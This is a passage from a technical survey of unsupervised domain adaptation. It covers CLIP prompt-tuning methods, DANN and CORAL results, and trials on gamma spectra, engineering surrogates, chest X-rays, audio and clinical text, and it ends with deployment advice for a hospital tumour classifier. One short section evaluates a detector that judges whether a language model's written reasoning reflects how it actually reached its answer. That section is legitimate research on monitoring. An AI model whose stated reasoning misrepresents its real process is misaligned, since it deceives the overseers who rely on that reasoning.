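Ge and colleagues' method, DAPL, keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and replaces the words around the class name in the prompt with learned vectors. Some of these vectors are shared by both domains, and others are specific to one. With $K$ classes, this gives $2K$ prompts, one for each class in each domain. DAPL trains them so that, for example, a source photograph of a clock matches the source clock prompt better than the target clock prompt. It uses source labels to train the source prompts and CLIP's zero-shot predictions as pseudo-labels to train the target prompts, discarding predictions below a confidence threshold.

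This is close to the opposite of DANN, since the classifier uses the difference between the domains instead of removing it. Ge and colleagues argue that alignment can destroy information about the classes when class and style are entangled in the features. They tested several kinds of prompt on VisDA with a ResNet-101:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "A photo of a" and the class name | 84.4 |
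| Learned, same for both domains | 85.5 |
| Learned, same for both domains, different for each class | 86.2 |
| Learned, with separate parts for source and target | 86.9 |

Learned prompts with separate parts for the two domains score 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than learned prompts without them. Almost all of DAPL's 2.5-point gain over zero-shot CLIP comes from the person, plant and knife classes, which rose by 14.0, 9.2 and 7.5 points. None of these runs used an alignment loss, so they show that CLIP can improve without alignment, but not that alignment would have done harm.

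DAPL also trains faster than DANN, taking 5.3 hours on VisDA compared with 38.3 on the same type of GPU. It is easy to tune, with accuracy staying between 86.6% and 86.9% for confidence thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7. A user who has no target labels for choosing settings therefore risks less with DAPL than with DANN or CDAN, although Ge and colleagues varied only the threshold and the prompt length.

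*AD-CLIP* (Singha, Pal and colleagues, 2023) adds a form of alignment to learned prompts. It describes style by the mean and standard deviation of the features at each layer of the image encoder, and builds part of the prompt from these statistics. One loss penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the source and target prompt embeddings, and another penalizes uncertain predictions on the target. The image encoder is frozen, so training doesn't bring the source and target image features closer together.

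AD-CLIP beat DAPL on VisDA by 0.8 points with ResNet-101, 1.2 with ViT-B/16 and 2.2 with the larger ViT-L/14. The divergence loss accounts for an unknown part of these small gains, because the methods also build their prompts differently and DAPL has no uncertainty penalty.

### What an alignment loss adds to prompt tuning

*Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (PDA) has the most informative ablation. PDA has two branches. The base branch learns prompts from source labels and from CLIP's pseudo-labels on the target. The alignment branch averages the features of the images CLIP is most confident about in each class, separately for source and target. It then uses an attention layer to mix these class averages into the features of every image, and applies the same classification losses to the result. PDA has no discriminator and doesn't penalize the distance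 between the domains, so it aligns them more loosely than DANN or CORAL.

The table adds one loss at a time, with a ViT-B/16 encoder. Scores are target accuracies (%).

| Training | Office-Home | Office-31 | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 82.1 | 77.5 | 88.9 |
| Prompts learned from source labels | 84.2 | 89.6 | 83.5 |
| Adding the alignment branch on source images | 84.6 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
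| Adding pseudo-labels in the base branch | 85.2 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| Adding pseudo-labels in the alignment branch | 85.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 |

The two steps that involve the alignment branch together add 0.9 points on Office-Home and Office-31, and 2.4 on VisDA. The last step also trains on the pseudo-labels a second time, and no run uses pseudo-labels without the alignment branch, so some of this gain may come from the pseudo-labels rather than from alignment.

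On VisDA, learning from source labels lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, and most of the later steps only recovered this loss. The complete method is 0.8 points better than CLIP with no further training. CLIP learned from web images, which are probably more like VisDA's target photographs than its source renderings, so fitting the prompts to the renderings makes the classifier less accurate on the photographs.

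*Cross-Domain Attribute Alignment with CLIP* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents VisTA, a method that aligns predictions. VisTA learns one set of prompts for the source and another for the target, classifies each image with both, and penalizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions. Accuracy on Office-Home was 82.4% for zero-shot CLIP, 83.5% for VisTA without this loss, and 85.3% for VisTA with it. But Mi and colleagues also merged the two sets of prompts into one when they removed the loss, so the 1.8-point difference is the combined effect of both changes.

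VisTA addresses a harder problem than ordinary UDA because the target classes arrive in groups and the model must not forget the earlier ones. The VisTA paper also re-ran several CLIP-based UDA methods in this setting with ViT-B/16. CoOp learns prompts from source labels only, DAMP aligns image and text embeddings, and PGA encourages the gradients from different domains to agree.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | DomainNet (126 classes) |
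|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 77.4 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| CoOp (source-only) | 89.1 | 82.7 | 81.2 |
| DAPL | 79.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| AD-CLIP | 87.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| DAMP | 84.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| PGA | 75.1 | 70.5 | 80.9 |
| VisTA | 89.4 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

DAMP and PGA did worse than source-only prompts on all three datasets. DAPL and AD-CLIP gained at most 1.4 points over zero-shot CLIP on Office-Home and DomainNet. The comparison is unfair to all four methods, because none of them has protection against forgetting. DAMP is among the better methods in ordinary UDA, with 87.1% on Office-Home in Li and colleagues' tables. Still, a user whose target data arrive in batches could easily end up with a model worse than the original CLIP.

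In *SPACE*, Manesco and colleagues use a classical alignment loss, MMD. They use the class prompts to define a subspace of CLIP's feature space and split each image's features into a part inside this subspace, which should carry the class, and a residual, which should carry the style. The classifier uses only the first part. The MMD loss aligns only the residuals, so it can affect predictions only indirectly, by changing the last block of the image encoder, which produces the features for both parts.

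SPACE scores 83.6% on Office-Home with a ResNet-50, almost 12 points above zero-shot CLIP. On VisDA it scores 87.5% with a ResNet-101, which is about three points above zero-shot CLIP but below several earlier CLIP-based methods. Its accuracy on trucks is 42.4%, compared with 63.3% for zero-shot CLIP in Ge and colleagues' table. Manesco and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's text embeddings for "car" and "truck" being close together, which leaves few confident pseudo-labels for either class. SPACE also trains on source labels and pseudo-labels and updates part of the encoder, and they report no run without the MMD loss, so the Office-Home result is not evidence that MMD helped.

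*Multi-Prompt Progressive Alignment for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several labelled source domains and reports 91.8% on Office-Home and 64.1% on DomainNet. Its method, MP²A, learns prompts for each source-target pair, passes them through a small auto-encoder, and penalizes disagreement between the predictions from different prompts. It also starts with the classes that are easiest for CLIP, adds small trainable modules to the image encoder, and gets its first pseudo-labels from models trained on the source domains. Because the method has so many parts, one can't tell from the scores alone how much the alignment contributes.

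### Pseudo-labels without alignment

Feng and colleagues dropped both the alignment loss and the source images. They froze CLIP and added a vector $r_k$ to each class's text embedding $t_k$, giving the new embedding $t'_k=t_k+r_k$. They trained only the $r_k$, on CLIP's confident predictions for the target images.

| Target accuracy (%) | DomainNet, five targets | Office-Home, three targets |
|---|---|---|
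| Zero-shot CLIP | 51.3 | 80.4 |
| With the style in the prompt | 54.3 | 80.9 |
| With self-training as well | 56.6 | 84.1 |

On DomainNet, naming the style helped slightly more than self-training. Self-training raised accuracy on paintings by 5.6 points but did not improve it on quick drawings, where CLIP got more than four in five images wrong.

The Office-Home result also gives a rough estimate of how much PDA's extra parts help. With labelled photographs as the source, PDA averages 83.9% on the same three targets with the same encoder, while Feng and colleagues get 84.1% without source images or alignment. PDA started from a zero-shot score 0.7 points lower, so its gain is slightly larger, at 4.3 points compared with 3.7. Source labels, image prompts and the alignment branch together seem to add about half a point here.

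PADCLIP (Lai et al., 2023) fine-tunes the image encoder on pseudo-labels. CLIP tends to favour some classes, and training on its predictions would reinforce this bias, so PADCLIP tries to correct it. VisTA (Mi et al.) uses a correction of this kind, $\hat p=p-\tau\log q$, where $p$ is the prediction for one image, $q$ is a running average of the predictions over many images, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. This lowers the relative scores of classes that the model predicts too often.

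In Li and colleagues' tables, PADCLIP with ViT-B/16 scores 86.7% on Office-Home, 90.9% on VisDA and 63.7% on DomainNet, which is 4.3, 2.0 and 7.5 points above zero-shot CLIP. DAPL gains 1.6, 0.6 and 3.6 points over zero-shot CLIP on the same datasets. Westfechtel, Zhang and Harada (2023) combine CLIP's knowledge with UDA by self-distillation, which trains a model on its own predictions. Manesco and colleagues list this method at 78.8% on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 and 89.1% on VisDA with a ResNet-101, about seven and five points above zero-shot CLIP.

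The differences among recent methods are small. In Li and colleagues' tables, the UDA methods with a ViT-B/16 encoder score between 84.0% and 88.4% on Office-Home and between 89.5% and 91.7% on VisDA. All of them score below MIC, which reaches 92.8% on VisDA without using text. RCL, a distillation method that adapts without access to the source images, reaches 93.2% on VisDA and 90.2% on Office-Home. PACE, Liao and colleagues' combination of seven image-only networks, had already reached 90.4% on Office-Home in 2022.

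Training prompts on pseudo-labels can also fail. In *Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Vuong, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained prompts on three labelled Office-Home domains and tested them on the fourth. These source prompts averaged 75.2% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for zero-shot CLIP. They then trained partly shared source and target prompts together, using CLIP's pseudo-labels for the target. The source prompts stayed within 0.1 percentage points of their earlier average, but the target prompts averaged only 48.4%. DAPL trains its target prompts in a similar way and outperforms zero-shot CLIP, so the failure probably depends on details of the training.

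They also trained target prompts on the true target labels and got 97.3% accuracy. If they measured this on the training images, as UDA studies often do, some of that accuracy comes from memorization. Even so, the result suggests that CLIP's frozen features already separate most of the classes and that the text embeddings are in the wrong places. Johansson and colleagues, and later Cheng and colleagues, had already reached the same conclusion about classifiers trained on source labels. Vuong and colleagues therefore use an optimal-transport distance to align the text embeddings with the target images, instead of aligning source images with target images.

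### DANN and CORAL on CLIP's image encoder

*Domain Prompt Learning for Efficiently Adapting CLIP to Unseen Domains* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) applied plain DANN and CORAL to CLIP. The study fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on four DomainBed datasets, holding out one domain at a time. One of these datasets, VLCS, consists of photographs from four older collections. The study followed DomainBed's protocol and selected models on held-out source data. Because this is domain generalization, the alignment losses used no target data.

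| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.3 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 34.1 | 73.7 |
| ERM | 82.7 | 92.9 | 78.1 | 50.2 | 75.9 |
| CORAL | 82.0 | 93.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 76.9 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 52.2 | 77.0 |
| DPL | 84.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 52.6 | 79.6 |

DANN and CORAL beat ERM by about one point on average. They did slightly worse on ResNet-50, where CORAL tied with ERM and DANN lost to it. CORAL's gain comes mostly from the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, where it is 3.3 points ahead. On the other three datasets, neither method differs from ERM by more than a point, and ERM's standard deviation is about two points on PACS and Office-Home.

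On PACS and Office-Home, fine-tuning the encoder made CLIP worse than it was zero-shot, with or without alignment. On Office-Home, ERM scored 4.2 points below zero-shot CLIP and DANN scored 3.5 points below. But on Terra Incognita, where zero-shot CLIP can't recognise most of the animals from their names, fine-tuning added at least 16 points.

DPL, Zhang and colleagues' own method, freezes CLIP and trains a small network that produces a prompt for a domain from a batch of its unlabelled images. Like DAPL, it uses information about the domain instead of removing it. It beat DANN by 2.6 points, but it had the advantage of building its prompt from target images at test time.

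More careful fine-tuning helps far more than alignment did. Li and colleagues list CLIPood and CAR-FT, two methods for fine-tuning CLIP without losing its robustness. Neither uses target images. Over the same four datasets, both average more than 82%, at least five points above DANN, and both beat zero-shot CLIP on all four. Part of the gain from DANN and CORAL on CLIP may therefore come from repairing damage done by fine-tuning, as seemed to happen with DINOv3 on satellite images. CLIPood scores 63.5% on DomainNet, almost the same as PADCLIP's 63.7%, although CLIPood had labels from five domains and PADCLIP had labels from only one.

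### How much the source domain matters

Li and colleagues observe that CLIP-based UDA methods rely so heavily on CLIP's pseudo-labels that their accuracy on a given target is nearly the same whichever source domain they use. They conclude that the methods make little use of the information in the source data.

The Office-Home results allow a rough check. Each of the four targets has three possible sources. The last column below gives the difference between the best and worst source, averaged over the targets. All methods use a ViT-B/16.

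| Method | Learns from | Average accuracy (%) | Best minus worst source (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's image features | Source labels | 72.4 | 9.0 |
| CoOp | Source labels, class names | 83.9 | 1.6 |
| DAPL | Source labels, class names, pseudo-labels | 84.4 | 0.3 |
| PDA | The same, with an alignment branch | 85.7 | 0.6 |
| PADCLIP | Source labels, class names, pseudo-labels; updates the encoder | 86.7 | 2.3 |
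| SSRT | Source labels, self-training, no text | 85.4 | 2.5 |

The choice of source domain hardly matters for DAPL or PDA, as the survey observes, but it also matters little for CoOp, which uses no pseudo-labels. An ordinary linear classifier on the same image features is much more sensitive to the source and ten points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP. So most of the independence from the source seems to come from starting with class names, and pseudo-labels reduce the remaining difference between sources. This independence isn't unique to CLIP, since SSRT and PADCLIP depend on the source to about the same degree.

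Prompts from a single source domain can do worse than zero-shot CLIP. In Vuong and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests on Office-Home, they did so on six of the twelve source-target pairs.

Source labels matter a great deal on Office-31. In PDA's ablation, learning prompts from them raised accuracy from 77.5% to 89.6%. DAPL, which classifies the target with prompts trained on pseudo-labels, reached only 81.2% in the same paper, so it missed most of that gain. The choice of source domain also matters. With webcam pictures as the target, PDA scored 92.1% from Amazon product pictures and 98.1% from DSLR photographs, which show much the same objects as the webcam pictures. Anyone with a few source labels can compare zero-shot CLIP with source-trained prompts on held-out source images, but the VisDA results suggest that a gain there may not carry over to the target.

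### Whether DomainNet is still an unseen shift

CLIP has probably seen many sketches and paintings before adaptation, because DomainNet's images came largely from web searches and CLIP was trained on captioned web images. This weakens the usual interpretation of a DomainNet score, which assumes that the network has seen few such images. Feng and colleagues argue that CLIP's pretraining amounts to training on many source domains at once, which would explain why CLIP needs so little labelled source data. A high zero-shot score on clipart may therefore reflect clipart in the training data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar styles.

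The pattern of zero-shot scores fits this explanation. Naming the style in the prompt raises accuracy, which suggests that CLIP has learned what words such as "infograph" refer to. CLIP gets 71.4% of clipart and 64.2% of sketches right, but only 13.1% of quick drawings, which are rough doodles from an online game. Few web pages would carry anything similar with a caption. Camera-trap photographs, on which CLIP gets 34.1%, fit the same pattern. But both kinds of image are also hard for networks trained on ImageNet, so the low scores could reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

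To test directly whether CLIP does well on DomainNet's artistic styles because it saw similar images in training, researchers could train two image-text models of the same size on equal numbers of images from the same web collection, excluding sketches, clipart and paintings from one training set. If the model trained without them did much worse on those styles, familiarity would explain most of CLIP's success there, but if it did about as well, the explanation would be image-text training. Removing only exact copies of the test images would not be enough, since a model can learn what clipart looks like from other clipart.

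If CLIP has already learned to recognize both photographs and sketches, an alignment loss has little left to correct, and a small gain on DomainNet doesn't show how well alignment would work on shifts unfamiliar to CLIP. Shen and colleagues found that CLIP's features still differ between styles, but this need not cause errors. CORAL's largest gain on CLIP came on Terra Incognita, where zero-shot accuracy was lowest, though a three-point gain on one dataset is weak evidence of a pattern.

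This kind of overlap existed before CLIP, since ImageNet and VisDA's target domain both consist of photographs. CLIP's accuracy is still useful to someone who wants to classify clipart, but the overlap matters when people use a DomainNet score to predict how a model will do on images that are rare on the web.

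## Trials outside ordinary photographs

CLIP and the ImageNet networks learned from pictures of everyday things, so they offer little help with gamma-ray spectra or the stresses in a steel sheet. Alignment might help more with data like these, because the user can't switch to a stronger backbone. Several groups tested this in 2026, on data ranging from radiation detector readings to clinical notes.

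### From simulated to measured gamma spectra

Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector counts how many arrive at each energy. Identifying the isotope from this spectrum is a classification problem. Labelled measurements are expensive, so researchers often train on simulated spectra instead. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) tested seven adaptation methods on three shifts of this kind.

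In two of the shifts, the source was 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes, and the target was real spectra from a handheld detector that used either lanthanum bromide (15,091 spectra) or sodium iodide (10,440). In the third shift, different programs simulated the source and the target, and the network had to estimate the proportions of up to 14 isotopes in a mixture.

The experiments used five networks trained from scratch: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and three small transformers. For each network, source-only training and each adaptation method had a 100-trial hyperparameter search, followed by ten runs with different seeds. The table averages the target scores over the five networks. The last column shows how closely the estimated proportions match the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

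| Method | Lanthanum bromide, accuracy (%) | Sodium iodide, accuracy (%) | Simulation to simulation, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 76.7 | 76.4 | 64.2 |
| DANN | 91.4 | 89.7 | 67.1 |
| DAN (MMD penalty) | 88.4 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| Deep CORAL | 86.3 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| SimCLR | 85.3 | 86.3 | 61.6 |
| Training on target labels | 100 | 100 | 89.0 |

On the measured spectra, DANN gained 13 to 18 points in nine of the ten combinations of network and detector, far more than the variation between seeds. These are among the largest gains for alignment on any realistic shift. In the tenth combination, the convolutional network on sodium iodide, DANN gained 3.5 points. Between the two simulators, DANN gained only three points on average, and no method improved the convolutional network.

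When classifying potassium-40, a source-only transformer relied on a 32 keV X-ray peak that lanthanum bromide detectors themselves produce, and it got 17% of the spectra right. With DAN, the same transformer relied on potassium's own line at 1460 keV and got 83% right. In other cases, the source-only model relied on peaks from trace contaminants, which the simulations probably lacked. Adding common contaminants to the simulations might therefore remove some of the errors without any adaptation, much as colour augmentation did for tissue slides, but Lalor and colleagues did not try it.

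The SimCLR row is the closest to a contrastive alternative. It adds a contrastive loss on the target spectra to ordinary source training, with no alignment term, yet achieved about two thirds of DANN's gain. The only augmentation was random counting noise, so better augmentations might have closed more of the gap.

The paper doesn't state which score the search used to choose the adaptation settings. The target validation set kept its labels, so the search may have used them. The measured spectra are also an easy target domain, since every network reached 100% when trained on their labels. The simulated isotopes were equally common, but the paper doesn't give the proportions in the measured data.

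### Surrogates for engineering simulations

A neural surrogate is a network that predicts the output of a slow physical simulation from the design parameters. It often fails on parameters outside its training range. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem with four tasks: hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. Unlabelled target data are very easy to get, since they are designs that nobody has simulated yet.

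The alignment losses act on a small network that encodes the parameters, which is a questionable choice because the parameters determine the answer. If the encoder gives two different settings the same features, the surrogate's predictions for them can differ only through the shape of the simulated object. On hot rolling, the source and target outputs were also very different, with a proxy distance of 1.77 out of 2. Matching features when the outputs differ this much forces errors, for the same reason it does when class proportions change.

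Setinek and colleagues tested Deep CORAL, DANN, CMD (which also matches higher moments of the features) and DARE-GRAM (designed for regression). They trained 1,508 models, with four seeds per setting, and chose among them using source error, importance weighting, DEV or target labels. They report that for every surrogate, the best pair of method and selection criterion, which a user couldn't know in advance, lowered the average target error. The reduction was about a quarter for the best surrogate on each task.

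The size of that reduction is also doubtful. On hot rolling, the average error of the best surrogate, GraphSAGE, fell by 24%. But the errors in the six quantities that make up this average, such as stress and temperature, fell by only 3% to 14%. An average can't fall by a larger percentage than every error in it, so the adapted and unadapted averages were probably calculated differently. The mismatch is even clearer on source data, where the average fell by 20% but no single error fell by more than about 3%. The real reduction on hot rolling is probably closer to 9%. The other three tasks may have the same problem, since their average errors fell by similar amounts on source and target data.

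Errors in physical units avoid this problem. The table gives GraphSAGE's target error for one measure of stress, which was 15.7 megapascals without adaptation.

| Method | Chosen by source error | Importance weighting | DEV | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CORAL | 13.6 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| DANN | 46.0 | 38.6 | 72.1 | 14.0 |
| DARE-GRAM | 21.9 | 17.7 | 91.6 | 15.4 |
| CMD | 94.8 | 26.6 | 190.6 | 14.5 |

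When models were chosen using target labels, all four methods did slightly better than no adaptation. Without those labels, only Deep CORAL avoided doing worse, and its largest improvement, 2.1 megapascals, was smaller than the unadapted model's standard deviation across seeds (2.9). DANN's error was two to five times the unadapted model's. Its error on source data was nearly the same for good and bad models, so this error couldn't be used to identify the failures. Importance weighting and DEV rely on source examples that resemble the target, but the benchmark's source and target parameters come from ranges that don't overlap.

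Overall error can also fall while error on the quantity that matters rises. On sheet metal forming, the best combination raised the relative error in the stress profile that engineers check from 0.03 to 0.13. Unlike most users of adaptation, engineers can also run the simulator on a few target designs to get true labels.

### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied DANN to five collections of chest X-rays. Three come from large public datasets and show mostly adults, one shows children from a single medical centre, and one shows young children from clinics in rural Bangladesh. Each collection served as source and target for every other, giving 20 source-target pairs.

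Averaged over the 20 pairs, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.830 with source-only training and 0.866 with DANN. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random pneumonia image a higher score than a random normal one.

The DANN figure is the highest AUC on the target test images at any point in training, so it is an upper limit. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't estimate what a deployed model would achieve. They don't mention choosing the source-only checkpoint in the same way. In Ericsson and colleagues' experiments, that kind of selection added about two points of accuracy to source-only training, so part of the 0.036 gain may come from selection. The comparison also used only one seed.

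Class proportions favoured DANN in most pairs. The training code drew normal and pneumonia images equally often from the source, and the three adult collections were built with equal numbers of each, so the proportions matched in the 12 pairs with an adult target. Of the two children's collections, the Bangladeshi one was 42% pneumonia, a small mismatch, and the other was 74%. A hospital couldn't balance its unlabelled images this way, because it wouldn't know which ones showed pneumonia.

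The same study used a DenseNet-121 pretrained on chest X-rays to measure how well each collection's two classes separate, but didn't fine-tune it as a classifier. It is therefore unknown whether DANN with an ImageNet-pretrained network beats ordinary fine-tuning of one pretrained on X-rays.

Collections with clearly separated classes were the easiest targets but the worst sources. In all ten pairings, DANN did better when it adapted from the less separable collection to the more separable one. The same direction was better in eight of the ten pairings without adaptation, so the pattern seems to come from the data rather than from DANN. It needs confirmation because only five collections were tested.

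### Recordings from different devices

*Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (Dileep, Sharma and Rajan, 2026) tests adaptation between recording devices on the task of recognising places, such as parks and metro stations, from their sound. The source data were 10,215 clips from one device. Each of the five target devices had 750 unlabelled clips for adaptation and 330 for testing. Two of the target devices were real, and the other three were simulated by filtering the source device's recordings.

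Among these trials, only this one compares pretrained networks with one trained from scratch. DcaseNet was pretrained on earlier sound-classification datasets, and PaSST, a transformer, on ImageNet and a collection of two million sound clips. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over the target devices where there are several.

| Network | Source device | Other devices, source-only | Other devices, DANN | Other devices, CDAN |
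|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, from scratch | 61.2 | 24.5 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
| DcaseNet | 72.2 | 56.7 | 69.7 | 70.4 |
| PaSST | 84.5 | 63.9 | 72.0 | Failed to train |

Pretraining helped far more than alignment. PaSST without adaptation was 26 points more accurate than the small CNN with CDAN. But alignment also helped the pretrained networks. DANN raised PaSST's accuracy by 8 points and DcaseNet's by 13. It raised the small CNN's by 7, but lowered it on two of the simulated devices.

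The baselines had no augmentation, which is a serious weakness for this shift. The simulated targets are the first device's recordings filtered through another device's measured response, so filtering the training clips in a similar way would be an obvious augmentation. Dileep and colleagues also do not report a selection rule, the spread across seeds or the class proportions for each device.

### Text whose source predicts the label

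Suppose one clinic contributes notes mostly from patients with suspected drug problems, and another from ordinary admissions. A classifier trained on both may learn to recognise the clinic's writing style instead of mentions of drug use. It will then fail if the first clinic starts sending ordinary notes. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, called this provenance shift and tested 18 training methods on it, including ERM. DANN is designed to remove information about the source, so it looks well suited to this problem.

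In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and about 80% of those from the other were positive. These proportions were reversed at test time. The methods were trained on labelled texts from both sources, without any data from the test distribution. Each method was tried with 16 random hyperparameter settings, and the setting that did best on held-out texts from the training distribution was then run with five seeds. The table gives accuracy (%) in the worst group, where a group is one combination of source and label.

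| Method | Drug use in clinical notes | Death, from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| DANN | 85 | 36 | 52 | 57 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 87 | 37 | 45 | 56 |
| CORAL | 85 | 40 | 49 | 58 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

None of the alignment methods differed from ERM by more than a point on average. Upsampling and downsampling, which repeat or discard texts until label and source are no longer correlated, both did clearly better.

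The class proportions explain why plain DANN struggles, since perfect alignment would make the error rates on the two sources sum to at least 0.6. Class-conditional DANN avoids this problem by comparing only texts with the same label, but it did no better, so the class proportions cannot be the only reason. Resampling is simpler and works better when the source of each training text is known.

### Hidden states of language models

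Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers train detectors to judge whether this reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector on hidden states, the internal features of a language model, with a DANN penalty among its losses. Removing only this penalty raised the share of verdicts that flipped after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, from 10% to 18%. When the detector was trained on four language models and tested on others, removing the penalty lowered its AUC from 0.65 to 0.62.

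This is weak evidence that the penalty helps. The full detector gave no judgment on about half the cases, and it barely outperformed a simple ensemble overall. The paper also lists results for Claude-3 and GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public, yet its limitations section describes all eight models as having open internals and at most 8 billion parameters.

### Where alignment gained most

The first five trials differ in more than the type of data:

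| Trial | Gain over source-only training | Class proportions | Pretrained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma spectra, measured | 13 to 15 points (DANN) | Balanced source, target not reported | None tried |
| Hot rolling | About 9% less error (Deep CORAL) | No classes, but outputs differ | None tried |
| Chest X-rays | 0.036 AUC at most (DANN) | Matched in 12 of 20 pairs | Available but not tried |
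| Acoustic scenes | 7 to 13 points (DANN) | Not reported | Better than alignment from scratch |
| Text from two sources | None on average (DANN) | Deliberately mismatched | Not compared |

Alignment helped most when the data came from a different instrument, such as a new detector or microphone. Such a change distorts all classes in a broadly similar way, as does the change from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. Alignment failed on the text data, where the domain predicted the label. An explanation based on the kind of shift fits the earlier results better than the idea that alignment mainly makes up for missing pretraining.

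The acoustic trial is the only direct test of that idea, and its results suggest the opposite. DANN corrected about 9% of the small CNN's errors on other devices, 22% of PaSST's and 30% of DcaseNet's. DcaseNet's pretraining may have included recordings from the target devices, so its figure is less certain. The question remains open for gamma spectra because none of these trials compared DANN with a large network pretrained on spectra.

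## Choosing a robustness strategy for deployment

Suppose a hospital buys a tumour classifier that a company trained on other hospitals' slides. The classifier sorts small patches of lymph node tissue into tumour and normal. The hospital has thousands of unlabelled slides, and its pathologists have time to label 200 cases, each a single patch from one patient's slide.

DANN or CORAL could use the unlabelled slides, but both also need the labelled slides from the original training, as does retraining with a different backbone. The hospital therefore needs either the training data or the company's help for most of its options. A sensible order is to measure the drop in accuracy first, then improve the pretrained network and its fine-tuning, then estimate how common tumours are in the hospital's own slides, and try alignment last.

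### Measuring the drop

The drop in accuracy at a new hospital can be large or close to zero. On Camelyon17's test hospital, ERM scored 70.3% in the first WILDS study but 94.0% with the newer network in *HypCBC*, which leaves alignment little to correct. A hospital deploying a model needs labelled cases of its own to find out how large its drop is.

Suppose the pathologists label 100 randomly chosen cases and the classifier gets 80 right. The 95% margin of error is approximately

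$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}\approx 0.078,$$

so the true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. This is precise enough to detect a fall from 93% to 70%, but often not to choose between two models. Suppose a second model gets 84 of the same cases right, including 8 that the first model gets wrong, while the first gets 4 right that the second gets wrong. The margin on the four-point difference is nearly seven points, so either model could be the better one. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 285 cases.

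Labelling many patches on a few slides gives less information than these formulas suggest, because a classifier tends to be right or wrong on a whole slide at once. With $m$ patches per slide and a correlation of $\rho$ between results on the same slide, $n$ patches are equivalent to only about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.3, ten patches from each of ten slides are equivalent to about 27 independent cases, and the margin grows to 15 points. Benchmarks have the same problem. Camelyon17's test set has 85,054 patches, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that they come from only ten slides.

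Tumour patches are also rare. About 95% of the patches on a Camelyon17 slide are normal, so a random sample of 100 would include about five with tumour, and a classifier that labelled every patch normal would be about 95% accurate. To find out how many tumours the classifier misses, the hospital should add cases from patients with known metastases to the sample and report the error rates for tumour and normal tissue separately.

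### A backbone pretrained on tissue

Several groups have pretrained large networks on unlabelled pathology slides from many patients. A network trained on many stains and scanners may already represent the new hospital's tissue well, in which case a simple classifier on its features can transfer without alignment.

In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested seven pathology networks, with CLIP as a general-purpose comparison. The study froze each network, trained a logistic regression on 14,000 labelled patches from one Camelyon17 hospital, and tested it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. Average AUC was 0.885 with CLIP and 0.996 with the best pathology network, Virchow2. Even when Koyun included runs with as few as 140 training patches, each of the seven pathology networks averaged at least 0.966. These experiments did not use alignment, but it could improve very little on an AUC of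 0.996.

These results come from only about ten slides per hospital, with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities. Koyun tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a classifier's confidence. Fitting it on the source hospital made the probabilities for the target hospital less accurate in 16% of the tests.

Pretraining on pathology images also reduces the number of labelled slides needed. In *Domain-specific optimization and diverse evaluation of self-supervised models for histopathology* (2023), a network pretrained on pathology and fine-tuned on about a quarter of the slides worked about as well as one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on all of them. This held for grading prostate cancer and for finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes.

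A strong general-purpose network can also do well if the company fine-tunes it carefully. Teterwak and colleagues applied their ERM++ recipe to two WILDS tasks, with these accuracies (%) on held-out domains:

| Starting network | Hospital task | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.4 | 48.1 |
| CLIP | 93.7 | 48.2 |
| DINOv2 | 95.9 | 54.8 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 55.3 | 19.7 |

DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled general images, yet it scored 6.5 points higher than ResNet-50 on tissue images. Zero-shot CLIP was barely better than guessing, so the hospital can't replace its classifier with CLIP and a text prompt.

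### Fine-tuning that preserves the features

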